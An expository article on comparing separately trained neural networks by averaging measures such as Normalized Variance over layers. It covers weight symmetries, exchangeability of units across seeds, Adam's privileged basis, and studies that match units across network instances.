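# Comparing separately trained neural networks by averaging a measure over each layer

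## Units, layers and measures

Separately trained neural networks can be compared by computing a measure for every part of each network, averaging it over each layer, and comparing the averages. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. The weights start out random, and two runs that start from different weights usually produce networks that do the task about equally well but differ inside, part by part. Comparing how these networks work therefore requires a method that doesn't depend on matching individual parts. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) used layer averages in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* to study how networks respond when the input image is enlarged, shifted or rotated.

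### Layers, units and seeds

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, is a chain of functions. Each function takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next function. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* calls each function a layer and each number in the list it returns a unit. To get a unit's value, the computer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

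A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input. The chapter's example network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then a layer of 512 units, then 10 output units, one for each digit. Pictures of a 7 and a 3 produce different sets of 512 activations in the middle layer. A network's architecture consists of the number of layers, their widths and their types.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Each layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels or feature maps. A layer with 32 channels, each a 28-by-28 grid, outputs 25,088 numbers, so it is more practical to treat a whole channel as one unit. Terminology varies between papers, and Quiroga and colleagues use "activation" for both a unit and its value.

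The textbook chapter also has a network small enough to understand unit by unit. It takes three inputs x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and should return y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. Two hidden units are enough. In a version with hand-picked weights, the first unit is positive only when x and y are both 1, and the second only when x is 0 and z is 1. In a version trained from random weights, the units have swapped roles, and the first unit's response is also inverted. The second unit is large only when x and y are both 1, while the first is positive except when x is 0 and z is 1. Both networks compute the function to within about 1%.

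A computer's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In a training run, the seed determines the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. Networks that have the same architecture, dataset and training procedure and differ only in seed are instances of the same model.

Training several instances of a network takes several times as much compute as training one, but a single run cannot separate an effect of the architecture or the data from an accident of that run. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten instances of an image classifier and changed only the random starting weights. Accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each layer, they then computed the distances between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images.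 These distances were largely consistent across instances in the first layer, but in the last layer two instances shared on average only 44% of the variance. Instances trained on entirely separate images from the same categories differed by a comparable amount, so someone who had trained only one network on each set of images could easily have attributed the difference to the images.

Language models show the same problem in a milder form. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Most runs followed much the same course, but two of the ten at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had outlying accuracy and sudden spikes in training error. Even among ordinary runs, agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers settled at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.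 The paper's definition of stability is useful well beyond language models. It defines stability as the change in a quantity that random factors cause, measured by the standard deviation across runs, so a quantity with a small standard deviation is stable.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes generalization as a sampling problem. Researchers study a few instances and want to draw conclusions about others, but it is often unclear which parts of a finding should apply to those others.

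### A measure for one unit

A measure is a rule that gives each unit a number describing its behaviour over a set of inputs. One example is the share of inputs on which the unit's activation is above zero. Quiroga and colleagues wanted to measure invariance. A unit is invariant to rotation if its activation stays the same however the image is turned. Few units in a trained network are exactly invariant, so the measure has to quantify how far each unit is from invariance.

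Their starting point is a table for each unit. Every row is a sample, which for an image network means one image. Every column is a transformation, say a rotation by a particular angle, with "no rotation" among them. The entry in row i and column j is the unit's activation when the input is image i under transformation j. With two images and two angles, a unit might give this:

| | No rotation | Rotation by 90° |
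|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 7 |

Each row shows how rotating one image affects the unit, and each column shows how changing the image affects it at a fixed angle. The variance of all the entries together, about 6.7 here, mixes these two sources of variation, so we can't tell from it how much came from rotation. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues considered this measure and rejected it for that reason in *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, a 2019 conference paper.

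So the two directions get separate numbers. Both use the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean divided by one less than the number of values.

*Transformation Variance* (TV) is the average of the row variances. The first row, (1, 3), has mean 2 and deviations of −1 and 1, so its variance is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. The second row, (5, 7), also has variance 2, so TV is 2.

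*Sample Variance* (SV) is the variance of each column, averaged over the columns. The first column, (1, 5), has mean 3 and deviations of −2 and 2, so its variance is (4 + 4)/1 = 8. The second column, (3, 7), also has variance 8, so the SV is 8.

*Normalized Variance* (NV) is the first divided by the second:

NV = TV / SV = 2 / 8 = 0.25

Rotating an image changes this unit's activation, but with a quarter of the variance that comes from changing the image.

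TV is divided by SV because activations have no natural scale. If every entry in the table were ten times larger, TV would be 200 and SV would be 800. The unit would look a hundred times less invariant if judged by raw TV, but the ratio would still be 0.25. Quiroga and colleagues found that the raw variances in their networks differed considerably between layers and between datasets, which made them hard to compare.

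An NV of 0 means that every row is constant, so the unit is exactly invariant to the transformations in the table. When the NV is below 1, the transformations change the unit's activation less than a change of image does, and Quiroga and colleagues call the unit approximately invariant. An NV of 1 means that the two have equal effects, which can happen when the dataset already contains objects at many angles. When the NV is above 1, the transformations have the larger effect. Swapping the rows and columns of the example, so that the rows are (1, 5) and (3, 7), gives TV = 8, SV = 2 and an NV of 4.

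The label "approximately invariant" is generous for a unit with an NV of 0.9, which responds to rotation almost as strongly as to a new image. NV is also a purely relative measure. If the second row of the example were (50, 52) instead of (5, 7), rotation would change the activation by the same amount, but NV would fall from 0.25 to below 0.002 because the activations for the two images would be much further apart. Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose not to rescale the values to a range from 0 to 1 because there is no proper theory of approximate invariance to interpret them.

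NV needs a convention for the two cases where SV is zero. A unit that never changes has TV = 0 and SV = 0. It is dead, meaning it does nothing for the network, and Quiroga and colleagues give it an NV of 1 as a compromise. If SV is zero but TV is not, they set NV to infinity. They suspect that in such cases the transformations have produced images unlike anything in the original data.

For a channel of a convolutional layer, which has a grid of activations, the ratio is the average TV over all grid positions divided by the average Sample Variance (SV) over the same positions. Taking the ratio at each position and then averaging would let a few positions with tiny SV, often at the blank borders of the image, dominate the result.

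A real table is much larger than two by two, but it doesn't have to be huge. Quiroga and colleagues computed the measure from a reference table of 2,304 images by 2,304 transformations, then again from smaller tables. The error was at most 10.6% with 24 of each and at most 1.5% with 385 of each.

### The argument for layer means

NV gives one number per unit, and a network may have thousands or millions of units. In the 2019 conference paper, Quiroga and colleagues averaged NV over each whole network to test whether training on rotated images lowers it. For a simple network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the average was 0.34 with rotated training images and 0.65 without. For ResNet, a much deeper design, on the MNIST digits, it was 0.70 with rotation and 0.74 without. They trained one network of each kind. The gap of 0.31 looks like an effect of the training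 images, but the gap of 0.04 might be either such an effect or the sort of difference that two seeds produce on their own. Only training more instances could settle which.

With more instances comes the question of what to compare. The fullest comparison would set the NV of every unit in one instance beside the NV of its counterpart in the next. In the 2023 paper Quiroga and colleagues give up on this and average over each layer instead. Their justification takes only a few sentences, and spelled out it has four premises:

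1. Units do not correspond across instances. The unit in position 17 of a layer in one instance need not do what the unit in position 17 does in another.
2. Layers do correspond. The third layer of one instance does the same kind of work as the third layer of another.
3. A mean ignores the order of the units.
4. The mean still carries the information wanted.

If all four hold, it is fair to compare instances by a measure's mean over a layer, but not by its values for single units.

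The first premise, which Quiroga and colleagues state explicitly, is that single units are very hard to compare because their function changes from one set of trained weights to another. If this were false, averaging would discard detail for no benefit. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, since reordering them along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Quiroga and colleagues' pictures of a whole network, which show each layer as a column of coloured cells with one cell per unit, therefore have no pattern along the rows. Trott makes the same observation about attention heads, the components of a language model that fetch information from earlier words. Nothing in the standard design ties a given job to the first head of a layer rather than the second.

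The second premise gets much less support. Quiroga and colleagues say in a single clause that layers "are more stable in their function", and they do not test this separately. They did train thirty instances of each model and found that the layer means hardly varied between instances, as one would expect if the premise were true. But a stable average of one measure does not show that layers have the same function, because two layers could be equally invariant to rotation on average while responding to quite different things in the image. The instances that Mehrer and colleagues trained agreed closely in the first layer and much less in the last, which is a reason to take the premise more seriously for early layers than for late ones.

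The third premise is true by arithmetic, since the mean of a set of values does not depend on their order. The mean of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.4 in any order. But this guarantees equal means only when one layer is a reordered copy of the other, and separately trained layers are not exact copies in any order. For their means to agree, the distribution of the units' values must meet some further condition.

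Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the question being asked. Quiroga and colleagues want what they call a high-level view of a model's invariance. A mean per layer may well be enough to tell whether training on rotated images makes the last layers more invariant, but it can't identify the particular units that respond to rotation. A good deal of computing time depends on whether the premise holds. In *Medidas de Invarianza y Equivarianza a Transformaciones en Redes Neuronales Convolucionales*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, Quiroga (2020) argues that if the measure is stable across starting weights, training one instance is enough to learn a model's average invariance.

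## Why the same position does not mean the same unit

A network with two hidden units is enough to test the premise that units do not correspond across instances. Its only input is a number x. The first hidden unit has input weight 1 and returns ReLU(x), and the second has input weight −1 and returns ReLU(−x). The biases are zero and both output weights are 1, so the output is the sum of the two units. Only the first unit is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative, so the output is the absolute value |x|.

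In this example, the measure is each unit's mean activation over the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The first unit's activations are 1, 2 and 3, so its mean is 2. The second unit's activations are all 0, so its mean is 0. The layer mean is therefore 1.

Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the unit means from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The network still computes |x| because it adds the same two numbers, only in the other order. Comparing the original and swapped networks position by position would show a difference of 2 at both positions, while the layer mean is 1 in both networks.

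A different change to the original network does alter the layer mean. If we multiply the input weight of the ReLU(x) unit by 3 and divide its output weight by 3, its activations become 3, 6 and 9. The output weight of 1/3 scales them back to 1, 2 and 3 before the sum, so the network still computes |x|, but the layer mean is now 3.

| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Unit means | Layer mean |
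|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| First unit rescaled | 3, −1 | 1/3, 1 | 6, 0 | 3 |

So averaging removes the effect of order, while the effect of scale depends on the measure.

### Which changes leave the function alone

Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, uses the word symmetry for any change of weights that leaves the network's function as it was. Swapping units is a permutation symmetry, and multiplying and dividing by 3 is a rescaling symmetry. Both carry over to layers of any width. What a hidden layer passes on is a sum with one term per unit, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes as

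a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here w stands for a unit's input weights, b for its bias, a for its output weights and σ for the nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU. Reordering the terms does not change the sum. With ReLU, a positive factor can also move from the input weights and bias to the output weights without changing the sum, since, for example, ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z).

A layer of d units therefore has d! orderings and d independent scale factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). For the 512-unit layer of the digit classifier described earlier, 512! has 1,167 digits. In convolutional layers, whole channels can change places, but the weights inside a filter can't, because moving them produces a different convolution (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026).

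Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out whether a hidden layer has further symmetries of this kind. Let z be the list of sums in a layer before the activation function acts on each of them. An invertible matrix A is permitted if there is a second invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

If multiplying an activation function's input by an invertible matrix A always has the same effect as multiplying its output by an invertible matrix B, then multiplying a layer's weights and biases by A multiplies its activations by B. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of B cancels this change, so the network still computes the same function. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of matrices A that meet this condition the intertwiner group of the activation function.

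If A turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₂, 2z₁), ReLU then gives (ReLU(z₂), 2 ReLU(z₁)). This is the same swap and doubling applied after ReLU, so A is permitted. If A instead mixes the units by putting z₁ + z₂ in first place, it is not permitted, because ReLU(z₁ + z₂) would have to be a fixed combination of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). At both (1, 0) and (1, −1), ReLU(z₁) is 1 and ReLU(z₂) is 0, so any fixed combination has the same value at both points, but ReLU(z₁ + z₂) is 1 at the first and 0 at the second.

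The general theorem rules out mixing for every activation function that is neither constant nor a straight line and has a slope at all but finitely many points. The proof differentiates both sides of the equation with respect to zⱼ, which gives

aᵢⱼ σ′((Az)ᵢ) = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

The right-hand side depends on zⱼ alone. If row i of A had a second non-zero entry, in column k, changing zₖ would change the left-hand side but not the right, unless the slope σ′ were the same everywhere. So each row of A has a single non-zero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, and A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a number.

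The equation σ(az) = bσ(z), applied to a single unit, determines which numbers are allowed. For ReLU, the solutions are all positive a, with b = a, so the permitted transformations of a ReLU layer are exactly the permutations combined with positive scalings. The next table lists the allowed numbers for several other functions from Godfrey and colleagues, and for tanh and sine from *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024).

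| Activation function | Permitted changes to a hidden layer |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Reorder, multiply each unit by a positive number |
| tanh, sine | Reorder, flip signs |
| Sigmoid, GELU (a smoothed ReLU) | Reorder only |
| Power zᵈ | Reorder, multiply each unit by any non-zero number |
| None | Any invertible matrix |

Every row of the table includes reordering. The main network of Quiroga and colleagues uses a function called ELU, which returns z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z. For positive z, the equation requires b = a. For very negative z, it then approaches −1 = −a, so a must be 1. The hidden layers of that network therefore permit only reordering.

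These results cover changes that leave a network's output the same whatever its weights are. Particular weights can allow other changes too, and *Interfaces and Modules* calls these extra equivalences accidental. For example, if a unit's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without affecting the network's output.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the theory on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes over the data. Accuracy recovered far better after a random reordering of the units with positive scaling than after a random rotation. The later layers can adjust their weights to undo the reordering and scaling, but they cannot undo a rotation for every input.

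Rescaling symmetry is easier to break in practice than permutation symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces it. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, the ReLU(x) unit adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty in the original network and 9 + 1/9, about 9.1, after rescaling. Swapping the units does not change the penalty.

Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their channels. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer and trained only that layer. With an arbitrary linear connection, the joined network nearly matched the originals, which were about 91% accurate. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. That loss is small for such a restricted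 connection, but it is still a clear gap.

### Rotation in the residual stream

The last row of the table, with no activation function, matters for transformers, the design behind current language models. For each word or word fragment, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Because no activation function acts on the list itself, one can rotate the list, which mixes all its coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, and adjust the matrices to compensate.

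The rotation has to be the same throughout the network, because each layer adds its output to the same list. The symmetry also depends on how the list is normalized before each layer uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root mean square, which depends only on the list's length as a vector. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves that length at 5, so the divisor is the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, shows that the symmetry is exact with RMSNorm. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. Both steps depend on the axes, so the symmetry is only approximate with LayerNorm.

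Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates stand out, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. In a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values, above 6 or below -6. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which rises when a few values are extreme and should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

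They then used a version of the model with a normalization that does not depend on the axes, and rotated the trained weights. The model's error changed by much less than it varies between seeds. The function therefore does not depend on the rotation, so something in training must favour the standard axes. Changing the normalization had not removed the extreme coordinates. These coordinates were also unnecessary for learning, since versions trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned equally well. Their most likely remaining cause was Adam, the training algorithm.

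Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how fast the error changes with each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own past gradients. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount. Taking that amount as 1, a gradient of (3, 4) produces a move of (1, 1), with length √2. If the gradient is rotated to (5, 0), the move is (1, 0), with length 1. So with Adam, rotating before the step gives a different result from rotating after it, while with gradient descent the order makes no difference.

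*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes the effect to Adam squaring each gradient coordinate separately, and measures it inside attention heads. A head compares words using two matrices, but only their product affects the result, so rotating both together doesn't change the comparison. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by such rotations. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their matrix products differed by 56% by the end of training.

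In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus directly tested whether Adam causes a privileged basis in the residual stream. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum, whose updates, like those of plain gradient descent, don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. They used such a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. The result is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, though only at that size.

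Adam is biased towards the coordinate axes as a group, but not towards any particular axis. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) both produce equal moves along the two axes. Singh confirms that reordering the coordinates in any way reorders Adam's updates in the same way. An extreme value may well appear in coordinate 17 of one network, but it could just as easily have appeared in coordinate 900.

### Why a unit's number carries no information

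Permutation symmetry proves only that reordered copies of a network exist. Training might still always arrive at the same one, say with the most invariant unit first. Ruling this out takes an argument about probabilities, which Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, set out for fully connected networks:

1. The starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution. A reordered set of starting weights is therefore exactly as likely as the original set.
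2. A reordered network makes the same errors on the same data, so its gradient contains the same numbers in the new order.
3. Gradient descent and Adam apply one formula to every weight. A training step from the reordered start therefore gives the reordered result of the original step, and by repetition this holds for the whole run.
4. Reordered starts are equally likely and lead to reordered ends, so all reorderings of a trained network are equally likely.
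5. Every position in a layer therefore has the same distribution of outcomes over seeds.

The units in a layer are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution over random seeds. The values of any measure that depends only on what a unit does are therefore exchangeable too. For example, the Normalized Variance of unit 17 has the same distribution over seeds as that of unit 18 in the same layer.

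In the |x| network, if training finds the solution with weights of 1 and −1, ReLU(x) will be the first unit for half of the seeds. Each position then has a mean activation of 2 in half of the instances and 0 in the other half. In wider layers, two instances are much less likely to have their units in the same order. Even if their 512-unit layers were identical except for the order of the units, on average only one unit would be in the same position in both.

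Exchangeable units are not independent, however. Once the first unit of the |x| network is ReLU(x), the second has to be ReLU(−x). A unit's number has no meaning across separately trained networks, but within one network unit 17 is always the same unit, so a researcher can apply several measures to it and compare the results.

The conditions are mild. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) sets out similar conditions for reordering and rotating a network's inputs. Drawing the initial weights independently from the same distribution is enough for reordering, while rotation also requires that distribution to be normal. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to collections of networks trained by different recipes, provided that each recipe treats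 positions alike. The error that training minimizes and the rule for when to stop must not depend on the order of the units either. Quiroga and colleagues started every instance from different random weights and trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that also uses one formula for all weights. Their first premise is therefore sound for the hidden layers, in the sense that a unit's position does not indicate its function. This does not settle whether a unit has a counterpart at some other position.

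### When positions do correspond

Some units have a fixed role. In a digit classifier, the output unit for 7 stands for 7 in every trained network because the training labels assign it that digit, and each input unit is tied to a particular pixel. Tsuchida and colleagues' theorem therefore allows reordering only on the hidden side of the first and last weight matrices. Ignoring order in the output layer would be a mistake. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a measure that did so would treat two networks as equivalent even if they were fully confident in different classes.

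A designer can also give hidden units fixed roles. For example, if the training procedure always switches off the same chosen units at the same points in training, it does not treat all positions equally, and step 3 fails. Dropout, which switches off units at random, favours no position on average.

The argument fails at step 1 when networks share starting weights. Two runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the order of the data begin with the same unit 17, and some of the resemblance may last until the end of training. The same applies to fine-tuning, in which developers train copies of one trained parent network further on new data, because each copy inherits the parent's ordering of units. Piven and colleagues describe several earlier methods for generating network weights that avoided having to align the units by drawing their training examples from successive stages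 of a single run or from fine-tuned versions of one parent. For networks with such a common origin, comparing unit 17 with unit 17 is a reasonable place to start, and a layer mean would discard that correspondence.

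## Whether units can be matched by what they do

Even if a unit's position carries no information, its behaviour might identify it. In the |x| network, we can find ReLU(x) in any instance by feeding in a few numbers and looking for the unit that is active when x is positive. If every unit had a counterpart in the same layer of the other instance, we could reorder one network to match the other and compare Normalized Variance unit by unit, without layer means. Only experiments can settle this objection to layer means.

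### How matching works

Matching starts with running both networks on the same inputs and recording the activations of every unit. For a unit u in network A and a unit v in network B, the Pearson correlation is

ρ(u, v) = mean of (u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations over the inputs. The correlation is 1 if the two units rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if neither helps to predict the other with a straight line. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so rescaling symmetry causes no trouble here.

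The correlations form a table with a row for each unit of A and a column for each unit of B. A layer of three units might give this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

One-to-one assignment pairs each unit of A with a different unit of B so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. Here the best choice is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a sum of 1.9. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 would lower the sum to 1.7. A2 closely resembles B1, but B1 is already paired with A1, so A2 is paired with B2, which it hardly resembles. Because the method always returns a full set of pairs, even a unit without a counterpart gets a partner, and only the low correlation indicates that the pair means little.

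A looser version, called semi-matching, lets several units share a partner. A1 and A2 both go to B1, and B2 is left over.

The stricter rule of mutual nearest neighbours keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. A2's best match is B1, but B1's is A1, so A2 and B2 stay unpaired. The rule can therefore leave out units that have no counterpart, but it can also leave out a unit that has a good one, such as A2, whose correlation with B1 is 0.8. It also sets no minimum correlation, so two units that are each other's best match at 0.3 would still count as a pair. Anyone who uses the rule has to check how many pairs arise by chance.

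### Image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to match the units of large networks. They trained four instances of an image classifier with five convolutional layers on ImageNet, with similar accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%. For each layer, they correlated every channel of one instance with every channel of another over the validation images.

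In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Deeper in the network, counterparts became scarce:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because it means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Most units from the third layer onwards still did not reach it.

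Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, one-to-one assignment leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. So the choice of correlation probably doesn't explain the missing counterparts.

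Some units in one network corresponded to small groups of units in the other. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

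*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines a match between groups of units precisely. A group X in one network matches a group Y in another if each unit of X can be written as a weighted sum of Y's units, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that unit's size, and the reverse also holds. For example, suppose that units A1 and A2 in network A and units B1 and B2 in network B satisfy A1 = B1 + B2 and A2 = B1 + 2·B2 on every input. The units of A need not equal any unit of B, but each pair can reproduce the other exactly, since B2 = A2 − A1 and B1 = 2·A1 − A2. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can get the same information from either pair.

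Combining two matches gives another match, so there is always one largest match that contains all the others. The algorithm for finding it starts with all units of both layers. It repeatedly removes any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot reproduce closely enough, and stops when there are no such units. The maximum matching similarity is the share of units that are left.

Wang and colleagues trained five instances for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where both networks receive the same simple data, and often near the output, where both have to produce the same labels. Even in those layers, almost no single unit or small group of units had its own match in the other network.

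This looks worse than Li and colleagues' result, partly because the standard is much stricter. If two units correlate at 0.5, the best prediction of one from the other has an error of 87% of its standard deviation. The definition also counts all of a unit's activity, whether or not later layers use it. When Godfrey and colleagues joined networks with a linear connection, the joined networks kept nearly all their accuracy, which suggests that separately trained layers can share most of what matters for the task. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ so much or their measure is the wrong one.

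### Language models from different seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching units across five instances of each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) and compared every unit in the feedforward layers of one instance with every such unit in the other four.

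The larger size has 98,304 of these units, so any given unit will correlate with some unit in another instance by chance. To account for this, Gurnee and colleagues also correlated each unit with random mixtures of the other instance's units, and subtracted the highest of those correlations from the highest correlation with a real unit. The excess correlation is this difference averaged over the four other instances. It is large only if some individual unit is a much better match than the mixtures are. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

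Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units passed, about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2. Units that had a good match in one instance usually had one in all the others.

The universal units tend to have larger weights than other units. They are inactive on most tokens but occasionally strongly active, whereas the activations of other units typically follow something close to a bell curve. Many universal units have an obvious meaning. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another is active in medical texts, and for 18 of the 26 letters there is a unit that responds to that letter. Many also have near-duplicates within their own network, which complicates any method that matches units one to one.

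The percentage depends on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five instances of the smaller GPT-2 at several stages of training. At the last stage they examined, 11.33% of units passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. The group of universal units was fairly stable, with over 80% of those at one stage still universal at the next.

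Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of the universal units to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other units, which made up about 94% of the feedforward units. If the result is correct, the universal units matter much more than their small number suggests. But it would be surprising if a model could lose that many units with little effect, so the result needs replication.

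Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the lower share in the larger GPT-2 meant that universal units become rarer as models grow, but two sizes were too few to tell. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the baseline correlation Gurnee and colleagues subtracted may grow with model size, which would lower the share even if the real matches were just as good. A baseline that stays fixed across sizes would distinguish between these explanations.

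### Matches in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined a much wider range of sizes and did not subtract a baseline. They matched units that were mutual nearest neighbours and called them Rosetta Neurons. Their language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and their vision models from about 80 million to 5 billion. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia with OPT, so the models in each pair differed in design and often in training data, as well as in seed. Two instances of one model would probably share more of these units.

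The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of units N:

R = c·N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The fit was close, with R² around 0.99. An exponent below 1 means the number of matches grows while their share shrinks. With α = 0.6, doubling the number of units gives about 1.5 times as many matches, so the share falls by about a quarter. The language models ranged from roughly 40,000 to 2 million units, a factor of 50. Over that range, the share falls to about a third of its starting value if α is 0.7, and to about a seventh if α is 0.5.

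Dravid and colleagues checked whether the method alone could produce this trend. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. When they shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' inputs no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend. Accepting pairs that were among each other's few best matches increased the counts but kept the exponent in a similar range. The one clear exception to the trend was DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training adds constraints on the activations of intermediate layers. Its match counts did not rise steadily with size.

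They also propose an explanation for why some units match and others do not. Suppose that a unit responds mainly to one feature of the input, such as JavaScript code, and that other features add interference. Let s be the variance due to the main feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If two networks share the main feature but mix in the others independently, and both units have the same s, their correlation is

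ρ = s / (1 + s)

A unit's correlation with its counterpart is 0.9 at s = 9, 0.5 at s = 1, and 0.2 at s = 0.25. So two networks may represent the same features but have few matching units, because each combines the features differently.

The power law follows if features differ in importance and a network has limited capacity to give them their own units. Dravid and colleagues assume that the importance of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, and that the capacity is proportional to N. If the network divides this capacity optimally, the number of cleanly separated features grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2, but nobody measured β independently, so the fit is a weak test of the theory. The theory also predicts that matched units should become more selective in larger models while other units do not. This is a better test,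 and Dravid and colleagues found the predicted pattern in both language and vision models.

One matched unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript functions from code in six languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection.

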